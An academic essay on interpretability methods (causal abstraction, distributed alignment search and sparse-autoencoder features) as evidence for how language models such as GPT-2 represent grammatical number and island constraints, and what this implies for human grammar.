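Inferring what the model computes from a successful swap relies on the theory of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm.

The researcher first writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value. For agreement, one variable could hold the subject's number, and the rule for the verb would be to match it. The researcher also needs a translation from the model's states to the algorithm's, such as "a coordinate above 3 at the subject means plural". The algorithm is an abstraction of the model if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to alter the model, run it and translate the outcome. The second is to translate the alteration and then run the altered algorithm.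 If giving "man" the coordinate of "men" makes the model predict "are", the results match, because the algorithm also yields "are" when its number variable is set to plural. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the results match.

What such a result shows depends on the algorithm. The network that compared two pairs of items had to match an algorithm with two intermediate variables and a rule for combining them, so the match could have failed in many ways. The algorithm in the island study has one variable, "extractable", which determines whether the next token is a full stop or "the". Any state that settles the next token would fit it equally well. With an algorithm this simple, a good score shows little more than that the state controls the output, and interpreting that state as "extractable" needs separate support.

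### Any algorithm in any network

The translation in DAS is linear, since it only projects the activation vector onto a direction. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
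- Different inputs remain distinct at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In a simplified case, a sufficiently complex translation can work like a lookup table, because every sentence has its own activation vectors. It turns each vector into two entries, the value of the variable and an identifier for the sentence. A swap then produces a combination that no actual sentence has, such as "plural, sentence 17". The network's ordinary processing doesn't determine which activation vector should correspond to this combination, so the translation can assign it one that happens to produce the output the algorithm specifies. Every swap then succeeds even though the translation, rather than the network, contains the algorithm.

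Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations, using reversible neural networks. They reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights on the task of completing sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. These models cannot do the task, so in practice even the last condition is unnecessary.

Restricting the translation to linear maps makes failure possible again. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear translation aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training. A linear translation came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly tracked the model's own accuracy. The linear result therefore depends on what the model has learned.

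Even a linear translation may add something of its own, since it sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot formally justify their preference for the linear result. Linearity is also a weak restriction when there are few items. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 entries, so unless the vectors for sixteen phrases happen to be linearly dependent, some direction will separate any division of the phrases into two groups of eight. There are 6,435 such divisions, and most would correspond to no property that a linguist could name. Telling a real contrast from an arbitrary one therefore requires testing on phrases outside the training set.

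Claims about where a model processes something also depend on the restriction to linear methods. In a small network that compared two pairs of items, linear translations became much less accurate at the third layer, while non-linear ones stayed near perfect throughout. Boguraev and Mahowald report that the effect in Pythia and Qwen is weak until the final position. This means that no single direction gives much control at earlier positions, but the information may be there in another form.

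Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. They agree that each of these translations gives control over the network, so in a minimal sense the network implements all the algorithms, but they deny that every implementation explains something. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with untried inputs, and a translation that doesn't match how the system works is unlikely to do so. The experiments support this, since a non-linear translation trained on one set of names failed on another. On this view, an explanation of the model's behaviour must pass an out-of-distribution test, so the DAS directions that failed on Kumon and Yanaka's new vocabulary gave control over the training sentences without explaining how the model handles filler-gap dependencies.

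Linear methods may also miss structure that the model uses. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) prefer to leave the type of unit open and treat each proposed division of a model as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. So far, assuming linearity seems to lose little. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear translation, although some need more than one dimension.

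### The argument from a causal subspace

The case that a causal subspace represents some property Q has three premises.

1. Swapping the coordinate between two sentences changes the model's prediction.
2. The coordinate puts items that were absent from training in the right order.
3. Passages from the two ends of the direction differ in Q.
4. Therefore the model represents Q.

One objection to the first premise is that training created the effect, by linking two unrelated directions or activating a dormant pathway. A high score alone is therefore not enough, but a direction is good evidence for the use claim if it also passes control tasks and works with new words, as the number directions did in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*.

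The second premise is only a correlation, even though it appears in a causal study. Boguraev and Mahowald argue that a faithful mechanism has to account for the model's full range of behaviour, so they measure where the intermediate phrases lie. But they report no swaps between intermediate phrases. Those phrases might be in the right order only because the coordinate correlates with whatever determines the degree of blocking. A researcher could test this by giving one intermediate phrase the coordinate of another that is slightly more acceptable. If the coordinate itself determines the degree of blocking, the model's expectation of a gap should rise slightly.

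The third premise is weakened by the fact that lists from random directions also look coherent to readers. In addition, Boguraev and Mahowald measured the causal effect at "and" in coordinated verb phrases, whereas the passages they found most instructive have "to", "for" or "just" at the measured token. No one has shown that the coordinate has any effect at those words. This would be easy to check by taking the coordinate's value at "to" in "we sat down to make" and inserting it at "and" in "baked cookies and won". If a gap became more likely, later layers would be treating the two words alike in at least this respect.

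Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The training contrasts two sets of sentences, and any property that separates them reduces the loss equally well if later layers respond to it. The corpus does not remove this ambiguity, because properties that occur together in the training phrases tend to occur together in other English text. Suppose the coordinate measures only whether an object precedes "and", and that "and" joins steps of one event in 80 per cent of the passages without an object and in 10 per cent of those with one. Of the 75 passages at one end, about 60 would then describe steps of one event, compared with 7 or 8 at the other. A careful reader would correctly report that the meaning of "and" differs between the two groups of passages, but it would be wrong to conclude that the coordinate represents that difference.

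Boguraev and Mahowald present the difference in "and" only as a hypothesis, and say that they cannot observe which linguistic features drive the distinction. Their evidence supports the claim that GPT-2 uses something at "and" that separates extractable from unextractable phrases, and that in English text it tends to accompany a difference in how "and" relates its parts. Labeling it as a representation of that difference requires evidence from phrases such as "took an axe and whacked", which separate the competing properties.

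### The argument from a sparse-autoencoder feature

The corresponding argument for an SAE feature reaches a different conclusion.

1. The feature is active on text with property Q and inactive elsewhere.
2. Removing the feature changes the output as one would expect if Q mattered.
3. Therefore Q is one of the model's units.

Researchers do not supply a contrast when they train a sparse autoencoder, so no set of labeled examples can have suggested Q. The first premise is harder to support, because researchers usually describe a feature from its strongest activations, and absorption can leave the feature at zero on clear cases of Q. A feature for a single word may also appear in an untrained model. Researchers can address these doubts by sampling the full range of activation, testing the description on new sentences and repeating the analysis on a model with random weights.

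Removing a feature can also mislead, because it subtracts everything along the decoder direction, which may include more than the label mentions. For example, removing the feature for "short" also removed the absorbed information that the word starts with S. A test that separates the labeled property from other information along the direction, like the one by Chanin and colleagues, can support the claim that the model uses Q, especially if the feature is also compared with others of similar strength.

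The conclusion about units is the weak point because it claims more than that the model uses a direction. *Causal Abstraction* defines separate units as ones that allow independent interventions. Changing two units should give the same result in either order, and a second change to one unit should override the first. Directions at right angles meet these conditions, but overlapping ones need not. For example, suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the starting vector is (0, 0). Setting the coordinate along the first direction to 1 and then the coordinate along the second to 1 gives (1.24, 0.32), while the opposite order gives (1, 0.8). In the first case, the second change also moves the coordinate along (1, 0) from 1 to 1.24.

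A large dictionary has more decoder directions than the activation space has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. The definition also requires a one-to-one translation between activation vectors and units, and a dictionary that leaves out part of every vector can provide this only approximately. Training with a different seed or dictionary size may also divide the same vectors differently. Features that recur across many seeds deserve more confidence, but recurrence shows only that the training method reliably arrives at this division, not that the language model keeps Q apart from everything else.

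Causal subspaces are no better than sparse-autoencoder features at showing that a property is a separate unit. If researchers train one direction for number and another for gender, the standard loss does not make the two perpendicular. The multi-task version of distributed alignment search (DAS) comes closer to testing whether a property is a separate unit, because it also penalizes changes to other attributes.

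### Room for error

Harding requires that it be possible for a representation to be wrong. But on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that a noun is plural only if the noun is plural. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representation always required information in this strict sense, a representation could never be wrong. The statistical measure avoids this problem because a coordinate that is right 90 per cent of the time still carries information by that measure.

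Yetman objects that representations do not explain success or failure by themselves. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost every time. Pythia-70m may fail in a similar way. After "The boys that the mother", a feature copied from "boys" still promotes a plural verb, although the next verb should agree with "mother". The model may be misrepresenting the number of "mother", but it is at least as plausible that the feature correctly indicates that "boys" is plural and the model uses it in the wrong place. The output is the same under both descriptions, so only further interventions can distinguish them.

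Someone could also defend a label against counterevidence by calling every exception an error by the model. For example, the passage "my breast and yelled" lies at the unextractable end of GPT-2's direction, although beating one's breast and yelling form a natural sequence. This placement is an error if the direction represents the relation between events, but not if it represents whether an object precedes "and".

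Geiger, Harding and Icard note that if a system occasionally departs from a simple algorithm, one can always write a more complicated algorithm that includes the departures, and the system never errs relative to that algorithm. To say that the system misrepresents something is to choose the simpler, less accurate description, which is reasonable if it predicts new cases better. This suggests looking at the exceptions for the direction at "and" as a group. Occasional unrelated mistakes would be compatible with the label about events. But if nearly all the exceptions have an object before "and", the rival label predicts them, and calling them errors does not help explain them.

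Yetman's condition that a representation should enable robust behaviour across many tasks is useful because Harding's criteria apply to only one task at a time. A direction that controls "is" and "are" may meet Harding's criteria for agreement, but a linguist who says that the model represents plural number will expect the same direction to affect "these" and "they" too.

### Discovery and testing

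Peng and colleagues argue that simple baselines outperform SAEs when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer, but that SAEs are well suited to finding unknown concepts. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. In one of their examples, an SAE yields a list of concepts in news headlines, and a second step selects those that predict how many readers click. In another, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active as soon as a model had finished the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". This suggested that the model plans the next rhyme in advance, and interventions then confirmed it.

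The corpus reading of a causal subspace falls between testing a known concept and discovering an unknown one. The researcher knows the contrast and supplies the labels, but the result is a concept that the labels do not mention, the relational use of "and". Linguists had long discussed that use, so it was unknown only in the sense that Peng and colleagues intend. The work on grammatical number also falls between the two, since it uses an unsupervised dictionary to examine a well-known category. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction may be too sharp, and cite recent successes of SAEs with known concepts.

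Their more important point for linguists is that once someone has named a concept, people or another model can annotate the text for it directly, without using the feature. An unreliable feature then does little harm, because the annotations will expose a bad hypothesis. This is enough for headlines, where the question is about readers, and it would also be enough for a claim about English. Annotators could mark whether "and" joins steps of one event in a large set of coordinated phrases, and a linguist could check whether the marks predict which phrases allow extraction after controlling for transitivity. A claim about GPT-2 also requires testing the model itself with crossed phrases and an intervention.

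### When the search fails

If DAS finds no direction at some site, this shows at most that the training set did not yield a single direction there that controls the output and works on new items. The model may represent the property in a plane or along a curve, or at another token. The failure is still informative because DAS searches specifically for the property, using the model's output as a guide. It is more informative if the same procedure succeeds at that site for other properties, or succeeds in another model. In addition problems, for example, DAS found some sign of the carried 1 in Llama but not in Gemma.

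A failure to find an alignment is inconclusive even with more powerful translations. Sutter and colleagues tried to align their small network with an algorithm that copies the first input into a variable. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of translation, including the non-linear ones. Additional experiments suggested that the network retained the first input and that the translation had been too small to use it.

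The absence of an SAE feature for a property is much weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the autoencoder wasn't trained to find that property. The property may be spread over the features for individual words, lie in the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or be missing from the dictionary because the construction is rare. This applies, for example, to the missing singular noun features in the study of number. If a linear probe on the full vector also fails, the absence is stronger evidence, though a successful probe would again show only that the information is there.

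### From models to human grammar

Boguraev and Mahowald place their work among recent claims that language models can provide insight into linguistic structure, citing *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025). Results in models can support more than one kind of inference about human grammar, and some are safer than others.

The safest conclusion concerns what can be learned. Children hear few sentences with filler-gap dependencies, and they are often said to receive little evidence that islands are unacceptable. Many linguists have concluded that the constraints must be innate, and Cedric Boeckx has written that islands offer perhaps the strongest case for a mental module specific to language. A model that learns island distinctions from text, without a built-in rule about islands, is a counterexample to the general claim that learning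 them requires such a rule, however the model represents them. But Boguraev and Mahowald caution that their models see more data than a child does, so whether a child's experience is sufficient remains open.

Inferring the human mechanism from the model's is much riskier. Model scores correlate with human ratings, so the two agree to some extent about which phrases are acceptable, but different mechanisms can produce the same agreement. In the island study, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen all match the human ratings well, yet the interventions affect GPT-2 strongly from the first verb phrase onwards and the other two mainly at the end. If three language models with similar architectures and behaviour differ in this way, their behaviour is a poor guide to what happens in a person. Larger models may differ again, as Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge.

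Results from a model can suggest hypotheses about people that are specific enough to test. Researchers cannot swap a coordinate in a human brain, but they can test whether people behave as a hypothesis predicts. Besides the priming experiments on "and", Boguraev and Mahowald suggest tracking readers' eye movements to see whether the first verb phrase already shapes expectations about extraction. The multilingual study likewise offers its shared directions as a source of hypotheses about how people process different languages.

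Such tests are useful even if the interpretation of the model is wrong, because a hypothesis about people has to be judged by evidence from people. They can also show where the model and people differ. Human speakers allow extraction from Schmerling's example "took an axe and whacked" despite the object before "and". If GPT-2 predicts no gap there and its coordinate groups the phrase with "baked cookies and won", then its agreement with people on the original 33 phrases depended partly on a cue that people can override.
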